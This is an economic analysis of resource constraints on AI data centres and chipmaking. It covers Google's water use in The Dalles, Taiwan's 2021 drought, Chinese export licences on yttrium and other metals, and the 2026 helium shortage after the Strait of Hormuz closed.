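Google built its first data centre in The Dalles in 2006. The city has about 16,200 people and gets most of its water from the Dog River, a small river on Mount Hood. Google's share of the city's supply has grown, according to *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (Ehrlich, Oregon Public Broadcasting, 2026). OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google's data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026) gives the figure for 2025.

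| Year | Google's use (million gallons) | Share of the city's water |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 104 | 12% |
| 2021 | 355 | 29% |
| 2024 | 434 | about a third |
| 2025 | nearly 550 | nearly 40% |

Based on these shares, the city's water use excluding Google's grew by only about a tenth between 2012 and 2025. Google accounts for more than four-fifths of the total increase.

In September 2021 The Oregonian asked for Google's water use, and the county's district attorney agreed that it was a public record. The city of The Dalles sued to keep it secret, arguing that it was a trade secret. While the case was pending, the council unanimously approved two more data centres without disclosing how much water they would get, as Selsky reported in *City OKs Google data centers amid secrecy, water worries*. The city gave up after 13 months and released ten years of records, according to WaterWatch of Oregon's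 *Google's Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*. Google paid the city's legal fees. In March 2026 the mayor, Richard Mays, said the secrecy "is coming back to haunt us", according to Uplift Local's *Trust Issues Rise to the Surface in The Dalles Water Dispute* (2026).

Under the 2021 agreement Google paid $28.5 million for wells, storage tanks and pumps, about what a one-gigawatt data centre full of H100s would earn in a day. Google gave the city some of the smelter's groundwater rights and received a guaranteed yearly amount of water. It also got a 92 per cent discount on its property taxes. In October 2025 it handed over a system that stores rainy-season water underground for use in dry months, which Townsend, a Google executive, describes in *A new water infrastructure project is increasing water security in Oregon* (2025).

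The Dalles still needs about $260 million of work on its water system over 20 years. Google's taxes and other payments should cover almost a quarter, and loans and higher water rates will pay for the rest. *The Dalles' mayor called OPB's data center story inaccurate* (Ehrlich, 2026) reports that the city's plan forecasts a 99 per cent rise in residential rates by 2036. Much of the increase is for old equipment, however. Parts of the treatment plant are about 75 years old, and Columbia Community Connection reports that the city loses 17.5 per cent of its drinking water, which would be roughly half as much as Google used in 2024.

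The city also wants to more than triple the size of its reservoir by about 2040. A bill in Congress would give the city 150 acres of the national forest beside the reservoir, which would spare it a federal environmental review. The House passed the bill in December 2025, but it had not become law by late September 2026, according to *Action Needed to Stop the HR 655 Mt. Hood Land Grab*, an appeal against the bill by the campaigner Hough.

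City officials insist that the expansion isn't for Google, and plans for a bigger reservoir do go back to 1991. But in 2020 they told federal regulators that the existing one would be enough for at least ten years, and the version they now want is about 50% larger than the one in their 2006 plan. Google accounts for most of the growth in demand since 2006, so it benefits from the extra capacity whatever the city's motive.

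Water has not stopped Google from building data centres in The Dalles. The company had five there in October 2025 and expected to open a sixth in 2026, according to Columbia Gorge News.

### Taiwan's drought of 2021

In 2020 no typhoon reached Taiwan, for the first time in 56 years. Typhoons normally fill the island's reservoirs, and by the first half of 2021 some reservoirs had fallen below 5 per cent of capacity, according to Interconnected Disaster Risks' *Taiwan drought*. The drought came during a global chip shortage and threatened Taiwan's chip industry, which most of the world's electronics makers depended on.

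A chip factory typically uses two to four million gallons of water a day, according to Computing's *Taiwan prioritises chips over food production, suspends irrigation*. TSMC, which has several factories, cleans and reuses water, according to Barrett's (2021) *Taiwan's drought is exposing just how much water chipmakers like TSMC use*. Recycling makes a factory less dependent on the reservoir, but it also leaves less waste to cut in an emergency. A factory that already reuses 85 of every 100 gallons, for example, can't meet a large cut just by reducing waste.

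The government cut water supplies to two science parks in Taichung, where TSMC and the memory maker Micron have factories, by 15 per cent from 6 April. It cut off homes and other non-industrial users in the area for two days a week. The South China Morning Post's *Taiwan chip makers' water supplies cut as drought threatens island's reserves* also reports that the government spared Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters, from the new restrictions.

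TSMC made up the difference with tanker trucks. For a factory using two to four million gallons a day, a 15 per cent cut is 300,000 to 600,000 gallons, or 60 to 120 truckloads of 5,000 gallons each. A company with TSMC's income could manage that, but trucks could hardly have replaced the whole supply, which would have taken 400 to 800 loads a day for each factory. TSMC said the drought did not affect its production. Micron said that finding other water would raise its costs, according to the Bangkok Post.

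Farmers lost far more. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the government stopped irrigation on 183,000 acres, around a fifth of Taiwan's irrigated land. Tian Shou-shi, a rice farmer, complained that the chipmakers "don't feel any of this at all". The government compensated farmers for lost income. An official at its water agency argued that giving farmers priority would have been "lose-lose", because the rice harvest would have been poor even with irrigation.

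The government rationed water by order and favoured the chipmakers. A market would probably also have allocated the water to them. A commentator quoted in AmCham Taiwan's *Water Shortage Threatens Taiwan's Tech Industry Development* (2021) expected chipmakers to import water from Korea or Malaysia if they had to, given the value of their output. But in 2021 the state paid the farmers, whereas in a market the chipmakers would have paid them for the water.

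The government also built a desalination plant in Hsinchu and a pipeline to the city from the rainier north. Taiwan's chipmakers got through the drought partly because the state was willing to spend money and take water from other users, which companies can't count on everywhere.

### What water adds to the cost of a kilowatt-hour

The City of Hillsboro's published water rate for data centres is $5.17 per 748 gallons ($1.83 per thousand litres), plus a fixed monthly fee. At that rate, the 550 million gallons Google used in The Dalles would have cost about $3.8 million, roughly half the $7.3 million it paid in property taxes there in 2025.

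The cost of water per kilowatt-hour is the volume withdrawn per kilowatt-hour multiplied by the price. One large operator that rents out data-centre space reports that its evaporatively cooled sites consume 1.55 litres per kilowatt-hour. If that is 75 per cent of what they withdraw, they withdraw about 2.1 litres. The average for the biggest technology companies, which use less evaporation, is about 0.7 litres. The table uses Hillsboro's price for municipal water and, for illustration, assumed prices of half that for reclaimed wastewater and twice that for desalinated seawater.

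| Source of water | Price per 1,000 litres | Cost per kWh at 0.7 litres | Cost per kWh at 2.1 litres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed | $0.91 | 0.06 cents | 0.19 cents |
| Municipal | $1.83 | 0.13 cents | 0.38 cents |
| Desalinated | $3.65 | 0.26 cents | 0.77 cents |

Electricity for an H100 costs about 7.6 cents per kilowatt-hour on the figures used earlier. At a site that uses a lot of water, municipal water adds about 5 per cent to the cost of power, and desalinated water about 10 per cent. That is $50 or $100 a year for one H100, which brings in over $15,000 a year in rental income. Water would have to cost 20 times Hillsboro's price to cost as much as the electricity.

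Dry cooling limits how much a data centre's owner would pay for water. One company's mostly dry-cooled data centre in Nevada used 6.4 to 10.2 per cent more electricity over the year, for the same amount of computing, than another of its sites that relied heavily on evaporation. That would add $64 to $102 to a chip's $1,000 annual electricity bill, about the same as the cost of desalinated water. An owner who switched from municipal water costing $50 per chip would lose at most about $50 a year on each chip, or 0.3 per cent of its rent. As long as dry cooling was available, no plausible rise in the price of water would slow AI much.

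### When a town has no water to sell

The calculation assumes that a company can buy water at some price, but utilities rarely set prices by scarcity. Hillsboro bases its rates on studies, repeated every five or six years, of what it costs to serve each class of customer. A drought doesn't raise the price, so it gives a data centre no reason to save water. When a system runs out of capacity, the utility has to refuse new customers or make them wait, as an electric utility does.

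Several have done so. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day, and a representative of the water authority told a reporter, "We just don't have the water." The water utility in West Des Moines, Iowa, said in 2022 that it would consider new data centres only if they greatly reduced their peak water use. The Indiana site with the closed loop may not be able to run at full capacity until 2031, when the state-backed project that will supply its 8 million gallons a day is due to finish. Finding and developing a new water source can take 20 years or more.

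Developers have put two-thirds of the data centres begun since 2022 in areas that already had high water stress, according to the Water Foundation. Land, tax breaks and cheap power attract them, and water costs so little that it gives them almost no reason to build elsewhere.

Companies can often pay to overcome limits on water. One company agreed to spend $25 million on water and sewage works in Leesburg, Virginia, to secure about 640,000 gallons a day, and another pledged up to $400 million in Louisiana. Han and colleagues estimate that the new water capacity American data centres will need by 2030 is worth between $7 billion and $58 billion if the centres don't become more efficient. Even the higher figure is about a twelfth of the $700 billion that the Water Foundation expects technology companies to spend on American data centres in 2026.

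In June 2026, Google pledged $500 million for local water projects, and it aims to replenish more water than it consumes by 2030, as Willson (2026) reported in *Google vows $500M for local water projects amid data center push*. Such projects can help a river but do little for a town whose treatment plant can't meet demand on the hottest day of the year.

Money is less useful against local opposition. The Water Foundation found that residents' campaigns led to the cancellation of 20 American projects worth $41 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Water was a common complaint, as it has been in the push for moratoria. Secrecy can make the complaint harder to answer, as it did in The Dalles. Elsewhere in Oregon, residents often can't check a company's claims because the state has almost no reporting rules for the water its nearly 130 data centres use, according to the Sierra Club's *Data Centers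 Are Hogging This Town's Water*.

Northern Virginia's experience casts doubt on a forecast that water will matter even more than power in choosing data-centre sites within five years. The forecast comes from Energy and Environmental Economics, a consultancy that Han and colleagues cite. By 2024 the utility Loudoun Water was serving data centres with about 4 gigawatts of computing, which withdrew 10.9 million gallons on their busiest day. If they had all used evaporative cooling, they would have needed 20 to 50 million gallons, and the utility had less than 30 million to spare. They mostly used dry cooling instead, and the area still became the largest data-centre market in the world.

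Dry cooling makes the electricity shortage worse because it needs the most extra power on hot afternoons, when the grid has least to spare. The company building in Louisiana says evaporative cooling will cut its electricity demand at those times by 25 to 35 per cent. If a site has a fixed grid connection and no generators or batteries to cover the peak, a 25 per cent difference means it can run a quarter fewer chips with dry cooling. A site with one gigawatt of H100s would lose $2.5 billion a year in rent. Water capacity for a site that size would cost between $50 million and $1 billion to build, so where electricity is what limits growth, a developer has good reason to pay for a town's new waterworks, provided the town has a source of water to supply them.

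## Yttrium under Chinese export licences

Makers of chips and gas turbines need small amounts of yttrium, a metal that comes almost entirely from China. Since April 2025 foreign buyers have needed the Chinese government's permission to import it, so money does not guarantee a supply. By November 2026 yttrium cost more than a hundred times as much outside China as inside.

### Where AI depends on rare earths

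The rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry, including yttrium, neodymium, dysprosium, terbium and cerium. They occur together in the same ores, and separating them is harder than mining them.

Chipmakers depend on yttrium because they etch circuits into silicon with plasma, an electrically charged gas that also erodes the inside of the etching machine. Loose particles can then fall on the silicon and ruin chips. Toolmakers prevent this by coating the exposed parts with yttrium oxide, according to Wang's (王, 2026) article *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* on the Chinese news site Guancha.

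Gas turbines need yttrium because they burn fuel at temperatures that would destroy bare metal blades. Manufacturers coat the blades with zirconium oxide, a ceramic, mixed with some yttrium oxide so that it doesn't crack as it heats and cools. Many AI companies want turbines, and Bazilian, Matisek and Amoah warn in *The Hidden Supply Chain Risk in AI* (2026) that the AI build-out therefore depends on Chinese yttrium.

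Other rare earths have more familiar uses. Neodymium goes into the strong magnets in hard drives, cooling fans and factory machine motors, and a little dysprosium or terbium helps these magnets keep their strength when hot. Cerium oxide powder polishes glass and some of the layers on a chip.

The world uses very little yttrium compared with other metals. Wang cites an official American estimate that the ore mined worldwide in 2025 contained 10,000 to 15,000 tonnes of yttrium oxide. Global copper use is about 2,000 times as large. The United States imported 470 tons of yttrium products in 2024, or about twenty lorryloads.

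### The licences and the price

China began to require export licences for yttrium and six other rare earths in April 2025, in retaliation for American tariffs. That October, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce. China suspended a wider set of restrictions but kept the April licences. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027 (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). A summit in Shenzhen on 19 November produced no new agreement on rare earths, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

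The licences cut American supply almost at once. China sent the United States 333 tonnes of yttrium products in the eight months before they took effect and 17 tonnes in the eight months after. China cut exports to Japan later. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) traces those cuts to remarks about Taiwan by the Japanese prime minister in November 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, China sent Japan 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide, down from 887 a year earlier. Japan bought more from South Korea and the United States, but its total imports still fell by about 70 per cent, to 294 tonnes.

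China's total rare earth exports had almost completely recovered by May 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi to weigh rare earth truce extension, but China's curbs still* (2026). A consultant quoted by Reuters thought China was licensing exports selectively to keep its leverage over defence and advanced technology.

The table shows the price of yttrium oxide. The figures for 2025 come from *A new rare earth crisis is brewing as yttrium shortages spread* (Jackson, Lampert and colleagues, 2025), and the last figure comes from *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026).

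| Date | Outside China ($ per kg) | In China ($ per kg) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 6 | about 6 | 1 |
| November 2025 | 270 | 7 | 39 |
| February 2026 | about 430 | – | – |
| 10 November 2026 (Europe) | 1,150 | 9 | 125 |
| 17 November 2026 (North America) | 1,650 | 9 | 185 |

The price of yttrium was up 4,400 per cent by November 2025, and by February 2026 it was about 69 times its level of a year earlier. These figures are rough, because little yttrium is traded and the market is opaque. According to Stratfor's *Global* (2025), the price-reporting firm Argus put yttrium at $270 in the same week that its rival Asian Metal put it at $126. Forecasters underestimated the rise. CRU's *Rare earths prices reach an inflection point as the market heats up* forecast that the European price would reach 78 times the Chinese price in 2026.

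The price gap lasts because China enforces its export licences. Otherwise, traders would immediately buy yttrium in China for $9,000 a tonne and sell it in North America for $1.65 million. Wang reports that even suppliers with a licence hesitate to ship, for fear that a buyer will resell to someone China has restricted. AI demand did not cause the gap. A global shortage would have made yttrium expensive in China too, but the Chinese price rose by only about half. AI may be adding to demand for rare earths, which is the view of the investment firm Sprott as reported in *AI emerges as new driver of rare earth demand* (Tomesco, 2026), though Sprott runs a fund that invests in rare earth companies. But added demand can't explain why the same powder costs 185 times as much outside China.

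### What happened to production

Coating manufacturers ran short of yttrium first. In February 2026 the Taipei Times carried a Reuters report that two North American coating firms had temporarily stopped production. One of them was turning away smaller and overseas customers to save its yttrium for larger ones, including engine makers. Another company in the coating supply chain had run out and stopped selling products containing yttrium oxide.

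Japan's Mitsui Kinzoku had planned to buy yttrium in China, turn it into coating material for chipmaking tools and sell that to Chinese customers. It opened a sales office in Shenyang, China, in April 2026. By August its president was saying the company had no material to spare for China and might have to close the office.

The big turbine makers kept working. In November 2025 Mitsubishi Heavy said that its gas turbine business had no problems with the export controls, and Siemens Energy said it had seen no direct impact. GE Vernova's chief executive told investors that the company had enough yttrium for the rest of 2025 and some of 2026 (Kearney and Jackson, 2025, *GE Vernova working with US government to boost stocks of yttrium*). He didn't say how far into 2026 it would last.

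As of February 2026, Reuters had found no loss of jet engine or chip production. In November, the Japanese memory maker Kioxia and the engine-parts maker IHI said their production was unaffected. This is encouraging after 19 months of licences, but a few companies' statements can't rule out delays elsewhere.

In November 2025, six industry sources gave Jackson and his colleagues estimates of how long yttrium stocks outside China would last, and the longest was 12 months. One trader's stock had already shrunk from 200 tons to 5. Factories that were still running a year later must have found new supplies, used less or held more than anyone thought, which casts some doubt on the warnings. In October 2026, Japanese officials and traders warned again that shortages could disrupt chip production within months, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning*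 (2026). Japan's industry minister denied it. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the size of Japan's national stockpile is secret.

Shortages of other rare earths caused by Chinese controls forced car plants in the United States and Europe to shut down, according to S&P Global's *FACTBOX* (2026). Reuters reported that one large American company was losing hundreds of millions of dollars of revenue a month because it couldn't get an export licence, until the White House intervened.

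### A few kilograms in a billion-dollar power plant

By a rough calculation, the price of yttrium matters little to a turbine buyer. If the hot parts of a 400-megawatt turbine have 50 square metres of coating, 0.4 millimetres thick, the coating would weigh about 110 kilograms. At a typical 8 per cent, it would contain about 9 kilograms of yttrium oxide. Spraying wastes a lot of powder, so the manufacturer might buy 25 kilograms of the oxide, which would cost about $41,000 at $1,650 per kilogram. A gas plant of that size costs $1 billion at the $2,500 per kilowatt assumed earlier for on-site power, so yttrium makes up about 0.004 per cent of the plant's cost. If the assumed weight is ten times too low, the share is still only 0.04 per cent.

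Similarly, if a $5 million etching tool needs 2 kilograms of yttrium oxide, the oxide costs $3,300, or less than 0.1 per cent of the tool's price.

Going without yttrium would cost a data centre's owner far more than buying it. On these assumptions, a one-gigawatt data centre with 1.5 gigawatts of its own turbines would need about 94 kilograms of yttrium oxide, costing about $155,000. If it were filled with H100s, it would earn that much rent in eight minutes. If a lack of coatings delayed its turbines by a month after the chips had arrived, the owner would lose about $775 million, or 5,000 times the cost of the yttrium.

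This difference also helps explain why the price rose so high. A turbine maker will pay almost anything for a few kilograms of yttrium, so when supply shrank, the price had to rise until buyers with less valuable uses gave up. Yttrium also goes into ceramics, lighting and capacitors, small components that store electric charge. *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方* (Wu 吳, 2026) reports that Japanese capacitor makers are struggling to find new suppliers. The high price may therefore have protected AI's supply by pushing other users out of the market.

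New turbines probably need only a small part of the yttrium still available. GE Vernova and Siemens together plan to build about 54 gigawatts of turbines a year by 2028. At 25 kilograms per 400 megawatts, they would need 3.4 tonnes of yttrium oxide a year. Even ten times that amount would be about a ninth of what Japan managed to import in nine months of 2026. Existing turbines and jet engines need more, because their coatings wear out.

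On the same assumptions, a stockpile large enough for GE Vernova's planned 24 gigawatts would also be cheap, at about $2.5 million. Yttrium oxide is a stable powder that keeps for years, unlike liquid helium, which gradually boils away. However, Argus (2026) describes a market that has split between buyers with licences and buyers without, and a company without one may find nothing for sale.

If China refused every licence and stopped resale through other countries, turbine makers would have to use up their stocks and then find a substitute. GE Vernova is working on alternatives to some rare earths, but a few of these alternatives cost more or perform worse. Chipmakers might have longer to adapt. Richard Thurston, who runs Great Lakes Semiconductor, told Jackson and his colleagues that a shortage would slow production, raise costs and make equipment less efficient, but was unlikely to cause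 immediate shutdowns.

### The rare earth spike of 2010

China had also restricted rare earth exports in 2010. It cut its export quotas sharply, and that autumn it halted shipments to Japan for about two months after a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard vessels. By mid-2011 the prices of several rare earths had risen more than tenfold.

Buyers and miners responded much as Julian Simon would have predicted. Glassmakers recycled their cerium polishing powder, oil refiners put less lanthanum in their catalysts, and magnet makers used less dysprosium. The American company Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California. Lynas, an Australian company with Japanese backing, opened a mine in Western Australia and a separation plant in Malaysia. Prices had lost most of their gains by the end of 2012. China abolished its quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade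 Organization, and Molycorp went bankrupt the same year.

That response did not extend to yttrium, because the new mines mostly supplied light rare earths, such as neodymium and cerium. Yttrium is grouped with the heavy rare earths, which fewer ores contain in useful amounts. The Japanese trading house Sojitz made its deal with Lynas in 2011, but Lynas didn't produce separated heavy rare earths until May 2025, when it became the first company outside China to do so. It still doesn't produce yttrium. After prices collapsed, investors had little reason to pay for plants that could compete with China's, so the same dependence on China remained when it imposed its licences.

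### How long new supply will take

To separate rare earths, a refinery dissolves them in acid and mixes the liquid with a solvent that picks up slightly more of one metal than another. The difference is so small that the refinery has to repeat the step many times, often hundreds. CRU estimates that China has about 99 per cent of the world's separation capacity for heavy rare earths, according to Wang. Ore mined elsewhere often goes to China for processing, so a new mine alone does little to reduce reliance on China.

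Companies are building separation plants again, and a few have started to produce yttrium.

- USA Rare Earth delivered its first batch of yttrium oxide, from a demonstration plant in Colorado, on 9 November 2026.
- Lynas plans to produce yttrium in Malaysia in 2028.
- Solvay, which already separates rare earths in France, has signed a deal for Brazilian material that contains yttrium. Shipments should begin in 2028.
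- Shin-Etsu Chemical plans a refinery in Fukui, Japan, as Evelyn (2026) reported in *Shin-Etsu Chemical to launch rare earths refinery in Japan*. Wu puts the investment at 35 billion yen or more and says the plant will be able to refine yttrium.

Such plans can slip. In November 2025 ReElement Technologies, an Indiana company, told Jackson and his colleagues that it would be making 400 tons of yttrium oxide a year by March 2026, enough to replace most American imports. The price has since risen sixfold, which suggests much less has reached the market. The consultancy Benchmark expects American output of heavy rare earths as a whole to grow by 2031 but still fall short of demand, according to Gulf Times' *China’s rare earths dominance overshadows Trump’s talks with Xi* (2026).

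China could end the high price by issuing more licences, which weakens the incentive to invest. A refinery that opens in 2028 has to make money at 2028 prices. Experts told S&P Global in May 2026 that easing the controls could threaten billions of dollars of US government investment in rare earths. Molycorp's investors lost their money in much the same way.

Governments are trying to prevent a repeat by guaranteeing minimum prices. The American defence department has promised MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. The guarantee brought the company $8.1 million in the third quarter of 2026. A similar guarantee for yttrium would cost little. If the government guaranteed an illustrative $50 a kilogram on 470 tonnes a year and the price fell back to the Chinese level of $9, it would pay about $19 million a year. Any of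 the largest technology companies could afford to offer the guarantee itself, but it would still have to wait for the plants to be built.

### Gallium and other controlled metals

Gallium is a metal used in power converters and high-speed communication chips. China has restricted gallium exports since 2023, and in November 2026 the metal cost about 12 times as much abroad as in China, according to Bloomberg figures that Wang cites.

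AI's own demand matters more for gallium than for yttrium. The International Energy Agency, cited by Van de Graaf, estimates that data centres will account for more than a tenth of world gallium demand by 2030. If the elasticity of supply were 0.5, an extra 10 per cent of demand would raise the price by about 20 per cent. The export controls have had a far larger effect on the price. Gallium supply may also be easier to expand, because producers extract it from the liquid left over in aluminium refining, and many refineries outside China could add the equipment.

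China has added controls on tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium and molybdenum since late 2024, so a chipmaker with enough yttrium can still run short of another material. In February 2026 American chipmakers were waiting for Chinese licences to import scandium, another rare earth, which they need for parts in 5G phones. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Reuters that the United States produced no scandium and that existing stocks would probably last months rather than years.

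## Helium after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz

In March 2026 a war in the Persian Gulf cut off about a third of the world's supply of helium, a gas that chipmakers can't do without. By late June the main chipmakers had reported no significant effect, and that autumn TSMC announced record revenue. Chipmakers had access to stored helium and could pay more for new supplies than almost anyone else, so laboratories bore much of the shortage.

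### What helium does in a chip factory

Etching machines work in a vacuum, where there is no air to carry heat away from the silicon wafer. If the wafer overheats or heats unevenly, its circuits come out defective. The machine therefore feeds helium into a narrow gap under the wafer to conduct heat to a cooled plate below. TrendForce's *Asia Chipmakers Move to Tackle Helium Strain as Intel Gains Relative Buffer* (2026) lists other uses, including carrying chemicals into the machines that deposit thin films and finding leaks, since helium's tiny atoms escape through very small holes.

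A substitute for helium would have to conduct heat well without reacting with anything. Hydrogen conducts heat better than helium, but it burns. Neon doesn't react, but it conducts heat only about a third as well as helium. The physicist Moses Chan estimates in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that neon might also cost 10,000 times as much.

Helium forms underground over millions of years as radioactive elements decay, and some of it collects in natural gas fields. Gas companies separate it by chilling the gas until almost everything but the helium turns liquid. They make most of their money from the gas, so a higher helium price gives them little reason to pump more. A higher gas price can also reduce the helium supply. Health Policy Watch reports that Algeria sent 22 per cent more gas to Europe by pipeline in early 2026, and gas sold that way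 skips the stage where producers extract helium.

### The shutdown in Qatar

Qatar extracts its helium at Ras Laffan, the world's largest liquefied natural gas (LNG) plant. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and Iranian drones soon attacked the plant. Qatar's state gas company stopped production on 2 March, according to Fortune (2026). Two days later it declared force majeure, meaning events beyond its control prevented it from meeting its contracts. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, so Qatar couldn't ship what it had already produced.

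The table compares the loss with world supply and demand in 2025. The totals come from Lichtenberg's *The AI economy runs on helium* (2026), and Qatar's output comes from Gaulin's *How Lab Managers Can Respond to Helium Shortage 5.0*. The other figures are calculated from these, assuming chipmakers use a quarter of the total.

| Helium | Million cubic metres a year |
|---|---|
| World supply | 184 |
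| World demand | 170 |
| Qatar's output | 63 |
| Supply without Qatar | 121 |
| Shortfall without Qatar | 49 |
| Chipmakers' use | about 42 |

The spot price of helium, which buyers without long-term contracts pay, doubled within two weeks. In April, David Pan of the credit-rating firm Moody's warned that AI depended on "a critical, irreplaceable input" from Qatar. Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* reported that physical constraints were already limiting the AI economy. As late as June, Intel's chief executive called helium an overlooked bottleneck, according to Zafar's *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June* (2026).

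*The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production after ten weeks. The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected its profit margin to be about half a percentage point lower in each remaining quarter of the year. In late June, *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* (Petroni and Orru) reported that TSMC expected no significant impact. The European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics had seen no effect on their operations.

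The shortage lasted much longer than those reports assumed. Iran lifted its blockade in mid-June but declared the strait shut again within days, according to Asian Oil and Gas' *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). After an attack on a Qatari tanker on 7 July, Qatar sent no more LNG through the strait until the end of the month (The National's *Qatar sends first LNG shipment through Strait of Hormuz since tanker attack*, 2026). Other countries also limited their helium exports. Russia had restricted them in April, and China temporarily banned them on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East supply squeeze*, interpreted the ban as a sign that Beijing expected a long disruption.

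Qatari LNG traffic partly recovered in September, according to gCaptain's *Qatar Boosts LNG Traffic Via Hormuz as Global Shortage Bites* (2026). But CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling* described the helium market as worse in October than in spring, and in November Marketplace still put the loss at about 30 per cent of world helium supply. The crisis continued into December, when QatarEnergy was buying more LNG from the United States (Euronews' *QatarEnergy steps up US LNG purchases amid Hormuz crisis*, 2026).

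Even then, the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant. TSMC's revenue for the third quarter rose 50 per cent to a record $46.7 billion, according to KSL's *TSMC's third-quarter revenue surges to record, beating market forecast*. This is indirect evidence that TSMC wasn't running out of helium, since a company running out of an essential gas could hardly have grown so fast.

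### Why chipmakers kept their supply

Helium users were well placed when the war began, because supply had exceeded demand in 2025 and gas companies had built a lot of storage. Linde, the largest of them, had just opened a cavern in Texas with room for more than 85 million cubic metres, or half a year of world demand. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of Moody's told Petroni and Orru that existing caverns held more helium than the chip industry uses in a year. Chipmakers mostly buy helium from gas companies on long contracts, which the companies could honour by drawing on their caverns.

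Recycling reduced the amount of helium chipmakers had to replace. TSMC's leading factories recover 80 to 90 per cent of their helium, although some steps, such as leak detection, lose nearly all the gas.

The United States produces more helium than Qatar and could redirect some of it to Asia. Taiwan needed it most, since nearly 88 per cent of its rare-gas imports came from Qatar in 2025, according to Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026). By July the United States was the leading source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data in Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026). Samsung and SK Hynix signed additional long-term contracts with Linde and the American company Air Products at higher prices.

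Chipmakers could easily afford those prices. TrendForce cites a report that helium makes up less than 1 per cent of the cost of making a wafer. TSMC's production costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about $16 billion, or 34 per cent of its revenue, based on figures in Park's (박, 2026) *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. If helium made up a full 1 per cent of those costs and its price tripled, TSMC would pay about $320 million more that quarter, which is less than it earns in a day. Quinn-Barabanov concluded that chipmakers have "almost no sensitivity to high helium prices" and can outbid nearly all other users.

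When helium is scarce, gas companies supply chipmakers and medical imaging first and put researchers lower down, alongside sellers of party balloons, the consultant Phil Kornbluth explains in Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin* (2026). A low-priority customer may get less helium than it ordered even if it offers to pay more. But smaller chipmakers can face limits too. One of the three suppliers to Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota has restricted how much it can have.

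### Who paid more or went without

Most helium buyers pay contract prices, which rose less than the spot price. Kornbluth estimated in Straight Arrow News' *From party balloons to MRI scans* that the spot market normally covers about 2 per cent of demand and had perhaps grown to 4 per cent. The gas company Nippon Sanso raised its Japanese prices by over 30 per cent from July, according to Chiang's *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%* (2026), and Linde raised what it charged one American university by 20 per cent in June (University of Washington's *Global Helium Shortage*).

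Laboratories fared worst. They use liquid helium to cool the magnets in instruments that analyse molecules, and some of those instruments are now idle. Yohei Miyanoiri of the University of Osaka told Physics Today that Japanese facilities without equipment to recycle helium were increasingly having to shut their instruments down. Linde told a biomedical imaging centre in Boston that it couldn't provide any liquid helium for the time being. The centre expected to turn off a magnet it uses for research on rodents if it found no other source.

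A facility at the University of Connecticut needed 2,000 litres of liquid helium to cool a second-hand machine. When its supplier declared force majeure, the facility found another that charged twice as much. At the $31.70 a litre that Northwestern University's supplier was charging, 2,000 litres would cost about $63,000. A doubled price is therefore a large expense for a single laboratory, whereas TSMC earns $63,000 in about ten seconds.

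Hospitals seem to have paid more without losing much supply. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Helium Supply Disruptions* reports rising costs and rationing by suppliers. But the scanner maker Philips saw no material impact on its customers. A purchasing group for thousands of American hospitals also said it saw no "signs of a blackout", according to Fierce Biotech's *MRI providers keep eye on rising helium prices amid war in Iran*. Like chipmakers, hospitals benefited from long contracts and priority for supply.

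### Dearer gas and electricity

The closure of the strait also cut the world's LNG supply by about 20 per cent. By April natural gas cost about 70 per cent more in Europe and Asia, according to Epoch AI. Taiwan and South Korea get 30 to 40 per cent of their electricity from gas.

TSMC spends less than 3 per cent of its revenue on electricity. If its power price rose as much as the price of gas, it would pay another $2.1 billion a year, or about 2 per cent of revenue. The actual increase should be smaller, because most of Taiwan's electricity comes from other fuels. Epoch cites a forecast that a year-long closure could push the European gas price to almost four times its pre-war level. If TSMC's power price also quadrupled, the extra cost would be less than 9 per cent of revenue, compared with an operating profit of more than half of revenue.

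Higher prices were therefore very unlikely to stop chip production, but a fuel shortage could have forced Taiwan to ration electricity. Epoch expected the government to supply chip factories ahead of other businesses, as it had done with water in 2021. Taiwan said that a major LNG producer had promised to meet its needs.

Epoch warned that a 10 to 20 per cent rise in total costs could end plans for some data centres in Europe and Asia. A data centre there spends a larger share of its income on power than a chip factory does. Suppose electricity for an H100 costs $2,000 a year in Europe, twice the American figure. A 70 per cent increase would add $1,400, or about 9 per cent of the chip's rental income. For an owner expecting a 20 per cent profit margin, that is nearly half the profit.

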